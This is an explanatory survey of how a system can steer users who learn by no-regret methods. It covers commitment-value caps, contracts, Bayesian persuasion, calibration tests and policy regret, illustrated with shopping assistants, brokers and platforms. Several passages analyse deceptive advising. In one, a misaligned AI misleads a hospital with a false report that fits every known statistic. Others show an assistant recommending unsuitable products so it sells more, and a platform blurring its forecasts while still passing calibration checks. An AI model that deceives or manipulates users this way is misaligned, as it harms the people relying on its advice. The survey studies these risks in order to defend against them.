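The game is built around the method's weakness, so we can't infer from the result how often real systems could exploit a given method. Finding the best schedule can also be very hard, even for a system that knows the user's payoffs and learning method completely. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of mean-based methods, no fast algorithm with this knowledge can always find a schedule within a certain fixed amount per round of the best one, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

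This protects the user only weakly, though, because the result concerns the hardest games, and a system can beat its commitment value without the best schedule. One change of behaviour halfway through was enough in the three-option game, as it was for the seller who gave an item away and then charged for it.

### How slowly the cap can bind

The cap holds exactly only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Hartline shows that after finitely many rounds, the system can earn at most its commitment value plus C times the user's swap regret per round, where C depends on the game. He gives an example in which C can be arbitrarily large.

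| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | $1, 0 | 0, 1 cent |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the system ever plays Up, Right is the user's best option and the system earns nothing, so its commitment value is zero. But if the user tolerates an average loss of half a cent, the system can play Up half the time while the user keeps choosing Left, and it earns 50 cents per round. In this game C is 100.

An ordinary learner can be nearly this slow. Suppose the user runs exponential weights, tuned for payoffs of up to $1, and the system plays Up every round. With two options, this method has low swap regret in the long run. Yet over 10,000 rounds the user chooses Left about 40% of the time, and the system earns about 40 cents per round. Over a million rounds, with the learning rate tuned for that length, the system still earns about 8 cents per round. A user who knew that only a cent was at stake could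 set a much higher learning rate, which would limit the system to less than a cent per round over 10,000 rounds.

An assistant that earns a large commission on one of two nearly identical products is in a similar position. The shopper loses almost nothing by picking the sponsored product, and so gets little evidence against it. The user in the example loses less than half a cent per round, so the system's excess earnings are a poor measure of harm.

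### What the system can still take

As in the shop game, the user may do badly even when the system earns no more than its commitment value. A seller who knows that an item is worth $10 to the user can charge $9.99 every time, and the user's best response is still to buy. Better learning can't help, because the user is already choosing the best option the system offers.

This protection can also help the system reach its commitment value sooner. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), a system can get close to this value against any no-swap-regret user in a number of rounds polynomial in the number of actions. Against users of some mean-based methods, the number of rounds grows exponentially. A user who would suffer under the commitment strategy might prefer the delay.

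### When both sides gain from a manipulable user

In some games the user is better off being manipulable. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies an employer who pays a worker for success but cannot see the worker's effort. The employer represents the system and the worker represents the user.

As an invented example, suppose a platform earns $100 whenever a freelancer's job succeeds, and decides how much of that to pass on.

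| Effort | Cost to the freelancer | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $0 | 25% |
| Medium | $15 | 50% |
| High | $55 | 100% |

The platform's best fixed contract is to pay nothing. The freelancer then makes a low effort and earns $0, while the platform earns an average of $25 per job. The platform would have to pay $60 per success to get medium effort or $80 to get high effort, and either way it would keep only $20 per job. A no-swap-regret freelancer limits the platform to an average of $25 per job, so the platform has no reason to offer a better contract.

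Against a mean-based freelancer, the platform can pay slightly more than $80 per success for 750 jobs and nothing for the next 250. The freelancer makes a high effort while the pay lasts. After job 750, the records are about $18,750 for both high and medium effort and $15,000 for low effort. Without pay, the record of high effort falls by $55 per job and that of medium effort by $15. Medium effort therefore stays ahead of low effort until job 1,000, and the freelancer does 250 jobs at medium effort for free.

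This manipulates the learning method, but the freelancer finishes with about $15,000 instead of the nothing they would get under the fixed contract, and the platform earns about $27,500 instead of $25,000. The extra money comes from the 750 jobs done with high effort, which no contract worth offering on its own would have produced.

When each job either succeeds or fails, Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the employer's best schedule against a mean-based worker can always take this form, with one contract for part of the time and no pay afterwards. They prove that both sides gain in a range of such problems, sometimes by an arbitrarily large factor, but in others only the employer gains. In the paper's opening example, the employer earns 5/12 per round, compared with 1/3 from the best fixed contract, and the worker ends up with almost nothing.

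The employer also has to know roughly when the relationship will end. If the freelancer had left after 750 jobs, the platform would have made $15,000, less than the $18,750 it would have made by paying nothing from the start. Guruganesh and colleagues show that the advantage an employer can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the range of possible end dates widens. A worker who might leave at any time therefore has some protection without changing how they learn.

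### Choosing a method without knowing the system's aims

Whether a user benefits from being manipulable depends on the system's objective, which the user often doesn't know. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, compare learning methods across every objective the system might have, assuming that the system always plays its best long-term strategy against the user's method. One method dominates another if the user does at least as well with it under every objective and clearly better under at least one. A method is Pareto-optimal if no other method dominates it.

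Exponential weights does badly by this standard. The three researchers find large classes of games in which some other method dominates it, whereas no method dominates a no-swap-regret method in this sense.

The proofs use a method's "menu", the set of all long-run patterns of play that a system can bring about against it. A pattern is how often each pair of actions occurs. All no-swap-regret methods have the same menu, so in the long run it makes no difference to the system which of them the user runs. The menu of every other no-regret method contains all of these patterns and possibly more.

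The extra patterns may hurt the user, as in the three-option game, or help, as with the freelancer. There are therefore infinitely many Pareto-optimal methods, and the one that dominates exponential weights is often not a no-swap-regret method. A user with a good guess about the system's aim could start from the no-swap-regret menu and add patterns that would benefit both sides. A user with no idea of the aim has good reason to add nothing, because the smallest menu leaves the system the least to exploit.

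### Users with private information

So far, the user's payoff has depended only on the chosen option and the system's action. But the user often knows something the system doesn't, such as what an item is worth to them that day.

Running a separate no-swap-regret method for each value does not extend the guarantee. The buyer who faced a free and then expensive item had only two bids, so low external regret at each value already meant low swap regret, yet the seller still earned more than the commitment value. Mansour and colleagues prove this with a two-value version of the same schedule.

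The proof of the cap fails because sorting the rounds by value now gives different frequencies for different values. Under the free-then-expensive schedule, the buyer paid 1/4 on average when the item was worth 1/4 and 1/2 when it was worth 1/2, which no single announced price could achieve. Separate methods limit a system only to what it could earn if it knew the user's value in every round, which for a seller is the item's full value.

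The remedy is to treat a whole plan, such as "buy when the item is worth 1/2, but not when it is worth 1/4", as one option. If the user has low regret for swapping plans, each group of rounds has a single set of frequencies for all values, and the proof works again.

The same behaviour can fit several mixtures of plans. A buyer who buys half the time at each of two values might be mixing "always buy" with "never buy", or "buy only at the low value" with "buy only at the high value". Mansour and colleagues define polytope swap regret using whichever mixture makes the regret smallest, and they prove that keeping it low is enough to limit the system to its commitment value. But their method must track every plan, and with ten bids and ten values there are ten billion plans.

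*Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024) shows that low polytope swap regret is also necessary, as long as none of the user's possible values is extremely rare. As in the simpler case, the proof constructs a game to exploit the method, but the system may need more actions than it had in the original game.

They also show how much private information matters in a two-bidder auction where the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. One bidder learns with a mean-based method, and the other knows this and plans accordingly. The planner can't beat the commitment value if the learner's value is fixed and publicly known, but can earn much more in some auctions if the learner's value is private and varies from round to round.

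*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) introduces profile swap regret, a measure that avoids the problem of the enormous number of plans because it depends only on the average pattern of play. It splits this pattern into pieces, each pairing one strategy of the system with one strategy of the user, and adds up what the user could have gained by responding better in each piece. As before, it uses the split that makes the total smallest. Keeping this measure low is necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation, and the paper gives a fast method for doing so.

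Calculating the measure for a given record of play is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it in general. A user can run a method that guarantees low regret, but someone who sees only the record may be unable to check that the regret was low. The result also assumes that the user sees the system's actions. The paper shows that polytope swap regret is again the right measure for users who see only the payoff each option would have given them.

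### Several users at once

In an online marketplace with many sellers, each using their own pricing software, the owner is the system and the sellers are the users. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the owner may be able to manipulate the sellers as a group even if every seller has low swap regret.

In their example, the system and two users each choose 0 or 1 in every round. Each user earns 1 for matching the system, and the system earns 1 when the two users differ. Both users run Blum and Mansour's method with exponential weights and randomize independently. If the system alternates between 0 and 1, neither choice ever builds up a much higher total payoff than the other. Both users therefore keep choosing almost evenly at random, so they differ about half the time and the system earns about 1/2 per round.

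No fixed strategy does as well. Even if the system tosses a fair coin every round, one number gets ahead by luck, so both users lean towards it and differ less often. Collina and colleagues prove a gap of only about 0.00001 per round, but a rough calculation from their formulas puts the true figure nearer 0.015, or 3% of what the system earns. The users lose nothing in this example, since they match the system half the time whether it alternates or tosses a coin. The example proves that joint manipulation is possible, but the payoffs would have to be different for it to harm users.

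Collina and colleagues also construct methods that protect the users jointly. All users keep the same running record of how far play has strayed from a target set of outcomes, in which the system uses a fixed strategy and every user responds as well as possible to it and to the other users. In each round, the users imagine a system whose goal is to push play further from the target. They compute a Nash equilibrium of the game with this imaginary system, a set of strategies from which nobody can gain by deviating alone, and each user plays their part in it. Over T rounds, the distance from the target shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

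Nobody knows a fast way to compute Nash equilibria in general. The paper proves that joint protection cannot avoid this obstacle, because any fast method for it would also find approximate equilibria quickly. Single-item auctions are an exception because their structure allows faster methods.

Joint protection also requires users to know one another's payoffs and all follow the same procedure. If one user stops following it in a way that affects another, the affected user can detect this from their own earnings and fall back on individual protection. Sellers who shared a secret source of random numbers could avoid the problem by acting as a single user, but competitors may not trust each other enough, and regulators often restrict what they may share.

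## An adviser whose recommendations are accurate on average and still steer

So far, the system has mostly steered through prices, pay and the options on offer. An assistant may control none of these and still know something the user doesn't, such as whether a product will suit them. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how much an adviser can gain by choosing what to reveal, and economists now call the problem by the paper's title.

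### Thirty suitable products and sixty sales

In their best-known example, which Chen and Lin (2023) retell in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, a prosecutor always wants a conviction, and a judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The same numbers can be applied to a shopping assistant. Suppose a product suits the user with probability 0.3. The user gains 1 from buying it if it suits them and loses 1 if it doesn't. The assistant knows which products suit the user and earns a commission on every sale.

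Without advice, the user buys nothing, because the average purchase would lose 0.4. With honest advice, the user buys the 30 suitable products in every 100 and gains 30. The assistant earns more by recommending every suitable product and 3/7 of the unsuitable ones, which makes 30 of each. A recommended product then suits the user half the time. The user loses nothing on average by following the advice, so they have no reason to ignore it. Sales double to 60, and the user's gain falls from 30 to 0. (If the user needs a positive reason to buy, the assistant can recommend 29 unsuitable products instead of 30.)

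No other rule sells more, because the user buys only if recommended products suit them at least half the time, and with only 30 suitable products, the assistant can recommend at most 60. In general, an adviser's messages split the user's starting belief into several new beliefs, which must average back to the starting one. Here, the user's belief that a product is suitable starts at 0.3, then rises to 0.5 for the 60% of products that are recommended and falls to 0 for the other 40%, so the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The adviser can produce any split with the right average and picks the most profitable one. The resulting 60% sales rate is the assistant's commitment value.

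Whether this is manipulation depends on the baseline. The user does much worse than with an honest adviser, but no worse than without an adviser. The honest adviser seems the fairer comparison if the owner presents the assistant as working for the user.

The calculation assumes that the user knows the assistant's rule and that the assistant keeps to it. If the assistant couldn't commit to the rule, it would have an incentive to recommend everything, and a user who expected this would ignore its recommendations. Few real assistants publish such a rule, but users can check an adviser's record or learn from experience how far to trust its advice, and either can replace a commitment.

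### Checking forecasts against outcomes

The standard check on a forecaster is calibration. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, turn it into a test that a user repeats every round. Write N(f) for the number of times the adviser has given the forecast f in T rounds, and s(f) for the share of those rounds in which the event happened. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the adviser passes if

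Σ_f (N(f)/T) × |s(f) − f| ≤ ε

where the tolerance ε shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. While the adviser passes, the user takes each forecast at face value and makes the best choice on that basis. While it fails, the user ignores it, which costs the adviser money.

In the first example, each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.8. A truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. In a sample of ten days, it rains on four of the five days with an 80% forecast and one of the five with a 20% forecast, so this forecaster passes. A second forecaster blurs the forecasts to 60% and 40%. It rains on three of the five days with a 60% forecast and two of the five with a 40% forecast, so this forecaster also passes. A third forecaster exaggerates the forecasts to 100% and 0% and fails.

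The shopping assistant has the same choices if it states the chance that each product suits the user.

| Forecasts for 100 products | Passes the test? | Products bought | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the 30 suitable ones, 0% for the rest | Yes | 30 | 30 |
| 50% for 60 products, half of them suitable, and 0% for the rest | Yes | 60 | 0 |
| 30% for every product | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 100% for 60 products, half of them suitable, and 0% for the rest | No | None once it has failed | |

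Jain and Perchet prove that calibration always leaves this kind of freedom when the pattern of events is stable over time. An adviser who knows the true chances can merge truthful forecasts in any proportions, as long as each merged forecast matches the resulting frequency, but can never spread them further apart. If the penalty for failing the calibration test is high enough, the most the adviser can earn in the long run equals the commitment value of the persuasion problem. The assistant can therefore pass the test and sell 60 products without announcing or promising anything.

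A high enough penalty for failing the test outweighs anything the adviser could gain by failing it occasionally. The adviser could fail in unfavourable rounds to get a better mix of rounds in which the user listens, but the gain is at most proportional to the number of failures.

An adviser that merges cases this way can end up saying the opposite of what it knows. In another example from the paper, a financial platform forecasts a market that repeats the previous day's direction 95% of the time, so the true chance of a rise is always 95% or 5%. The platform earns money from the time users spend on it, and vague forecasts make them stay longer to look for more information. It also gains from a reputation for precision. For some weightings of these two interests, its best calibrated policy is to forecast only 85% or 15%. When the true chance is 95%, it says 85% eight times out of nine and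 15% the ninth time. When the true chance is 5%, it does the reverse. The market then rises on exactly 85% of the days with an 85% forecast, since 8/9 × 95% + 1/9 × 5% = 85%.

Passing a calibration test doesn't prove that an adviser knows anything, either. The assistant that says 30% for every product passes, and Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster with no knowledge of a process can pass whatever the process is. An adviser that knows more gains more from steering, but its calibration score may be no better.

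Jain and Perchet defend the test by proving that a user who acts on calibrated forecasts has no regret, meaning that after each forecast, no fixed choice would have done better on average. The user who buys all 60 products with a 50% forecast has no regret, because buying none of them would also have gained nothing. Regret measures what the user could have gained with the information they received, so it doesn't count losses caused by information the adviser withheld.

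### Users who learn what advice is worth

Instead of testing forecasts, a user can keep a record of how each choice has paid after each message. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, work out what an adviser can earn from someone who does this. Write U\* for the commitment value, and Reg and SReg for the user's total regret and swap regret over T rounds, with choices compared separately for each message. The adviser's average earnings have a floor against any no-regret user and a ceiling against a no-swap-regret user:

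floor: U\* − O(√(Reg/T))

ceiling: U\* + O(SReg/T)

The O(·) stands for "at most a constant times", and the constant grows if some states of the world are rare. The adviser can reach the floor with one fixed rule, knowing only how large the user's regret might be. The ceiling extends the earlier cap for no-swap-regret users to systems with information the user lacks. It holds even if the adviser sees the probabilities of the user's next choice before it acts.

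The shopping example shows why the floor is further from U\* than the ceiling. Suppose the user's regret and swap regret can each be as high as 1 per 100 products. To make its recommendations worth following, the assistant has to leave the user some gain, g, which reduces its sales by g. A user whose regret can be as high as 1 may still turn down a fraction 1/g of the recommendations. Sales are then (60 − g)(1 − 1/g), which is highest when g is about 7.7, so the assistant can count on only about 45.5 sales instead of 60. At best it makes 61, because a user who loses no more than 1 buys at most 31 unsuitable products along with the 30 suitable ones.

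An adviser can do much better if it can predict the user's mistakes, as it can when the user is a mean-based learner. Jain and Perchet give an example whose payoffs fit a broker who profits when clients bet wrongly. A market goes up or down each day. On half the days the broker knows the chance of a rise is 80%, and on the other half that it is 20%. The client bets on a direction, boldly or cautiously.

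| Bet | Client gains if right | Client gains if wrong | Broker earns if right | Broker earns if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cautious | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

A client who knows the odds bets boldly only when at least 75% sure. The broker's commitment value is 2 a day. Bold bets always earn the broker 2, and such a client's cautious bets are right at least half the time, so they earn the broker no more than 2 on average.

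Suppose the broker advises a mean-based client for 4,400 days. For the first 2,200 days it says "up" when the chance of a rise is 80% and "down" when it is 20%, and the client learns to bet boldly on the advice. Then the broker swaps the two words. The client keeps betting boldly on a fall for about 100 more "down" days, until cautious bets have as good a record. On the remaining 1,000 or so "down" days, the client bets cautiously on a fall, although the market rises 80% of the time, and the broker averages 3.2. The same happens in reverse after "up".

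The broker earns 11,200 in all, or about 2.55 a day. The client makes 22,000, compared with 28,160 from honest advice. They would have made the same 22,000 by betting cautiously every day without advice, so they have no regret. Lin and Chen use the same swap in a game with nearly the same payoffs as the earlier three-option game. Their adviser earns about 1/2 per round, although its commitment value in that game is zero.

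The calibration test would have protected this client. If the broker's words had been forecasts of 80% and 20%, the market would have risen on half of the days with a 20% forecast by the end, so they would have failed the test. Calibration still allows persuasion, but it can limit an adviser more than a common way of learning does.

### Recommendations that users don't regret following

The guarantees described so far depend on how the user chooses. A recommender can also be designed to keep the user's regret low, so that following its advice is sensible even for someone who uses it once.

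Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, study a platform that must sometimes recommend options it knows little about, because it can learn about them only if someone tries them. Each user would rather let others try them. Earlier solutions required all users to share the same beliefs about the options, and required the platform to know at least something about those beliefs. The new method works without either condition.

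The platform keeps its own swap regret low, measured in what users gain. Over all the rounds in which it recommended a given option, no other option would have been clearly better for users on average. This says nothing about any particular round. But a user who doesn't know their exact place in the queue can't tell which of those rounds they are in, so the average becomes their own expectation. Following the advice is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody expects to gain more than a small amount ε by ignoring it while everyone else follows. In simplified form, ε is of the order of

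r / (α(Δ − r − c − ρd))

Here r is the platform's swap regret, weighted by where the user thinks they might be in the queue. The user must believe that each option has at least probability α of being the best by a margin Δ. The term ρ is the fastest the user thinks payoffs could drift between rounds, d measures how spread out the user's possible positions in the queue are, and c shrinks as those positions spread out. The guarantee holds only if the bracketed expression is positive.

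The requirement that users be uncertain about their place is mild. A user may know that they are roughly the 113,000th customer, as long as their estimate could be off by about 500 places either way. The condition on α is more restrictive, because a user who is certain that an option is never the best has no reason to try it.

This guarantee still permits the persuasion in the shopping example. A user who follows the assistant's recommendations can't gain by refusing a recommended product and would lose by buying one it didn't recommend. The assistant therefore has zero swap regret, measured in the user's payoffs, even though the user gains nothing from the assistant's knowledge.

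Giving good advice is harder when users affect one another, as drivers do when a route planner sends too many of them down the same road. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) uses correlated equilibrium as the standard for advice worth following. In a correlated equilibrium, the platform draws each user's private recommendation from a known rule, and no user can gain by departing from theirs while the others comply. The platform doesn't know users' preferences and sees only whether they follow its recommendations, which lets it rule out some of the preferences they might have. After T rounds, its total regret, measured by how much users could gain by deviating, grows at most in proportion to nM log T, where n is the number of users and M is the number of combinations of actions.

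The bound grows slowly with time but rapidly with the number of users. With three routes to choose from, nM is 18 for two drivers and about 590,000 for ten. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone, since it only rules out gains that one user could make alone.

### Users who discount advice

People often give an algorithm's advice less weight than it deserves. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) models this with a number α between 0 and 1, the fraction of the distance the user's belief moves from its starting point to what the evidence supports. A user with α = 1 gives the advice its full weight, and one with α = 0 ignores it.

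In the shopping example, a user with α = 1/2 starts out 30% confident that a product is suitable and buys at 50%, so a recommendation has to be right 70% of the time to persuade them. The assistant can recommend only about 43 products, of which 13 are unsuitable, and the user gains about 17 instead of nothing. With α = 2/7, the user buys only if recommendations are always right, and gains the full 30. With a lower α, no advice persuades them and they gain nothing. A user can therefore benefit from scepticism, provided that the assistant knows how sceptical they are.

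The assistant can learn this from purchases alone. It loses a few sales if its recommendations are slightly more reliable than they need to be, but all of them if they are slightly less reliable. The method of Pan and colleagues starts with very reliable recommendations and lowers their quality in small steps. When the user stops buying, it returns to the last level that worked and starts a new phase, with a step size equal to the square of the previous one. Six phases are enough to find α to within one part in a million. The assistant's total loss compared with knowing α from the start grows like log log T, and Pan and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general.

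Pan and colleagues also prove that persuasion never leaves such a user worse off than no persuasion. If a message the user only partly believes is enough to change their choice, the full evidence supports the change even more strongly. But the model leaves out people who overreact. Extending the formula to α = 2 gives a user who buys even when recommendations are right only 40% of the time. The assistant could then sell them 75 products, 45 of them unsuitable, and they would lose 15.

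Since scepticism can benefit a user, they might fake it by turning down good recommendations early on. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) considers this problem for a language-model platform that charges by the token and so always wants the user to continue, even when it expects to fail at the task. The platform doesn't know how likely the user thinks success is. It narrows this down by watching when they stop, but waits a fixed number of rounds before acting on what it learns. A user who fakes scepticism therefore gives up something now for a benefit that comes much later. If the user values later benefits less than immediate ones, faking is seldom worth much, and the platform's total loss from not knowing the user's belief grows only like log² T over T rounds.

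### False reports that match every known figure

The advisers discussed so far all know the truth and face a user who eventually sees outcomes. Often, though, a decision-maker can check a report only against statistics they already have. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) uses a medical example to show how little such a check can achieve.

A hospital knows that 40% of its patients need a risky treatment. It asks an AI system how the need for treatment relates to a new attribute, which divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. Treating a patient who needs it counts as 1, and treating one who doesn't counts as −1. Without the AI, the hospital would treat nobody and score 0. Suppose everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. If the AI reports this, the hospital treats the right patients and scores 0.4 per patient. But a misaligned AI can report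 that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Since 2/3 × 60% = 40%, this report is consistent with everything the hospital knows. The hospital then treats the whole larger group, none of whom benefit, and scores −0.6.

The hospital can limit the damage by restricting what it tells the AI. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that picks out 1% of patients, it can cause mistreatment of at most that 1%. It can't get the other 99% treated, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment, which contradicts the known 25%. If 50% of patients need treatment, such a report is no longer contradictory, and the AI can mislead the hospital about either group. The restriction also limits how much an honest AI can help. When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, giving the AI more information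 improves the best case by exactly as much as it worsens the worst case, so how much to tell the AI depends on how far the hospital trusts it.

Checking calibration would expose this false report, since the AI forecast that the treatment would work for two thirds of the larger group and it worked for none. But the hospital would find out only by treating people who didn't need it.

An adviser can also mislead with figures that are all true. *Identification Design* (Rosenthal, 2026) gives an example equivalent to a study of 100 patients. Of the 50 who received a treatment, 10 recovered, and of the 50 who didn't, 5 recovered. A researcher who publishes only these totals makes the treatment appear to double the chance of recovery. The full data divide the patients into two types of 50. Nobody of the first type recovered, treated or not. Of the second type, 10 of the 40 treated patients recovered,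 as did 5 of the 10 untreated patients. If the types explain who received treatment, 12.5% of patients would recover if everyone were treated, and 25% would recover if nobody were.

Rosenthal's policymaker is cautious and compares the worst results consistent with the published data. These are 10% with treatment and 5% without, so the policymaker chooses to treat. The paper proves that in any problem of this type, a researcher can get such a policymaker to choose any treatment by withholding at most one dimension of the data. Knowing what the researcher wants doesn't help the policymaker, because the researcher could have published the same figures to get the same choice whichever possible truth was the real one.

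An accuracy test checks whether an adviser's forecasts match outcomes, so it can catch an assistant that overstates how often its recommendations are right, but not one that withholds what it knows. To detect withholding, a tester could take all the products with a 50% forecast and check whether the assistant's own data would have separated the suitable ones from the rest. In the shopping example, the data would have separated them perfectly. The tester needs that data because an assistant that really couldn't tell the 60 products apart would have had the same accuracy record. Jain and Perchet leave open which tests, if any, would make truthful forecasting an adviser's most profitable strategy.

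## A system that sees what the user does before it decides

A shop can fix its prices a month in advance or set them after watching what each customer does. A user's guarantees depend on how much the system knows about the user's choices when it sets a round's payoffs. They also depend on the kind of regret, because only policy regret, and not external or swap regret, includes how the system would have reacted if the user had chosen differently.

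| What the system knows | Can a user keep external and swap regret low? | Can a user keep policy regret low? |
|---|---|---|
| The choice the user is making | No | Only if the system forgets old choices |
| The probability of each choice | Yes | Only under stricter conditions |
| Past choices | Yes | Only if the system forgets old choices |
| Nothing | Yes | Yes, because it equals external regret |

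A system can harm users without knowing anything about their choices. The seller who gave an item away and then charged for it set the whole price schedule in advance, and still took nearly all of the buyer's gain.

### The choice itself

Suppose a shop sets an item's price at the checkout, after the customer has picked it. In the model, such a system can assign a payoff of 0 to the option the user chose and 1 to every other option. If it does this every round, the user earns nothing. With k options, the payoffs in each round add up to k − 1, so over n rounds the options earn an average of n(1 − 1/k) each, and the best option earns at least that much. The user's external regret is therefore at least 1 − 1/k per round, or 0.5 with two options and 0.9 with ten, however long they play. Swap regret is at least as large.

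Hartline uses this attack against users who don't randomize, but it works against any user if the system can see the result of the user's random draw before it sets the payoffs. Suppose a user tosses a fair coin to choose between two options in each of 1,000 rounds, and the system makes one option pay 1 and the other 0. If the system has the coin's odds but not the result of each toss, the user still earns about 500. If it sees each toss first, it can set the chosen option to 0 every time, and the user earns 0.

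The regret in this case overstates what the user could have gained. The payoffs of 1 were never available, because the system would have withdrawn whichever one the user chose. The user would also have earned 0 by sticking to any one option, so policy regret is zero. Better learning can't help this user, who needs an option that the system doesn't control, such as another shop.

### The probabilities of the next choice

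Now suppose the system has to fix the payoffs before the random draw, but knows how likely the user is to pick each option. A user who uses exponential weights and sees every option's payoff can't keep these probabilities secret, because they depend only on past payoffs, which the system set.

Write pᵢ(a) for the probability that the user picks option a in round i, and uᵢ(a) for its payoff. Since the payoffs can't depend on the draw, the user earns Σₐ pᵢ(a)uᵢ(a) on average in that round. Hartline's theorem for exponential weights is that for every sequence of payoffs between 0 and h,

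Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a)uᵢ(a) ≥ (1 − ε) × OPT − (h/ε) ln k

where OPT is the total of the best single option and ε is the learning rate. The theorem makes no assumption about where the payoffs came from. A system that looks at the probabilities before it sets the payoffs still produces some sequence, and the inequality holds for that sequence. The earlier bound of 2h√(ln k / n) per round therefore still applies.

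The user's actual total also depends on luck. The system can react to the user's past draws, but it can't make the next one unlucky. With payoffs between 0 and 1 over 10,000 rounds, the chance that bad luck lowers the user's total by more than 152 is at most 1%.

The bound on swap regret still holds for the same reason. In Blum and Mansour's method, each copy records the payoffs multiplied by a probability that the user set before the draw. Each copy has low regret on every sequence it could record, including one designed by a system that knows those probabilities. The cap at the commitment value and Lin and Chen's limit on what an adviser can earn therefore hold too.

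When users see only the payoff of the option they picked, their probabilities of choosing each option depend on their earlier random choices, so the system needs to see those choices to calculate the probabilities. Feng and Loh (2018) prove in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* that a version of EXP3 still keeps external regret to the order of √(kT) × ln(kT) over T rounds, however the system reacts to past choices.

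### Past choices

The same bounds hold for a system that sees only past choices, because it has no more information than one that also sees the probabilities. But when a system reacts to what the user does, low external regret is much weaker evidence that the user did well.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that the comparison then describes an impossible situation, in which the system reacts to the choices the user actually made but the user receives the payoffs of different choices.

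They illustrate this with a system that permanently penalizes one first choice. Every option has a payoff of 1 in the first round. If the user starts with option A, every option has a payoff of 0 from then on. Otherwise, every payoff stays at 1. The user never has any external regret, because all options have the same payoff in any given round. But a user who picks A first with probability 1/2 and plays for 1,000 rounds gets a total of 500.5 on average, while always choosing another option would have given 1,000.

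A user can even lower their external regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose the system always makes every option worthless in the round after a particular choice. A user who keeps repeating that choice earns nothing, but their regret stops growing, because external regret holds the system's offers fixed and no other option in those offers would have earned anything either. Arora, Dekel and Tewari say that a method that lowers regret this way only learns "how to make its competitors look bad".

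### Policy regret

To fix the comparison, the three researchers let the payoff in each round depend on the user's whole history. Write uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the payoff in round t after the choices a₁ to aₜ. The two kinds of regret are then

external regret = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

policy regret = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

External regret compares the real history with changes to one choice at a time, leaving the rest of the history as it was. Policy regret compares it with a history in which the same option is repeated from the start, so it includes how the system would have reacted. If the system never reacts, the two are equal.

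In an invented example, a shopper buys the same item online every week. It is worth $22 to them. They can buy it at once, or leave it in the cart for a day and then buy it, which costs them $1 in inconvenience. The shop hopes to win back hesitant customers, so it charges $15 if the shopper left the item in the cart the week before and $20 if they bought it at once. The first week's price is $20.

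| Per week, after the first | Always buys at once | Always leaves it in the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20 | $15 |
| Shopper's gain | $2 | $6 |
| Gain from the other option at the same price | $1 | $7 |
| External regret | $0 | $1 |
| Policy regret | $4 | $0 |

Over a year, the shopper who buys immediately gains $104 and has no external regret, because waiting at a price of $20 would only have been inconvenient. But the shopper would have gained $307 by leaving the item in the cart every week.

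The example of the unforgiven first choice also proves that no method can guarantee low policy regret in general. Any method picks some option first with a probability p above zero. If the system imposes the full loss in every round after that choice, the user loses about pT on average over T rounds. With two options, the likelier first choice has a probability of at least 1/2, so the user loses at least half of the total on average. A system could also impose this loss after every first choice except the one the user is least likely to make. With ten options, that choice has a probability of at most 1/10, so the user would lose at least 90% of the total on average.

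Systems that keep reacting can do similar damage. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe one that repeats EXP3's calculations from the user's past choices and payoffs. It then makes each option worse the more likely the user is to pick it, by giving an option with probability p a payoff of 1 − p. EXP3 drifts towards choosing evenly at random, so with two options the user gets a payoff of about 1/2 per round. Both options have about the same payoff throughout, so the user has hardly any external regret.

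A user who always took the first option would do much better. The system's copy of EXP3 lowers an option's probability each time the user takes it, so the first option's payoff would rise towards 1. By a rough calculation, this user's total payoff over 10,000 rounds would be about 9,900, compared with about 5,000 for EXP3. The advantage depends on the system wrongly continuing to predict that the user will follow EXP3. A system that predicted choices from the user's actual record would give this user the lowest payoff.

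### Systems that forget

If a system's offers always depend on the user's first choice, no user can make up for a bad one. But Arora, Dekel and Tewari show that a user can keep policy regret low if the offers depend only on the last m choices. The user divides the rounds into blocks of length τ, longer than m, and makes the same choice throughout each block. At the end of a block, the user enters its average payoff into an ordinary no-regret method, which picks the option for the next block.

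This works because the previous block no longer affects the system after m rounds. From then on, the system responds as if the user had always made the current choice, which is the comparison used in policy regret. In the cart example with five-week blocks, leaving the item in the cart averages $6 a week and buying at once averages $3 if the user left items in the cart during the previous block. If the user bought at once during that block, the averages are $5 and $2. Leaving the item in the cart is therefore $3 a week better in both cases, although it looks $1 worse in any single week.

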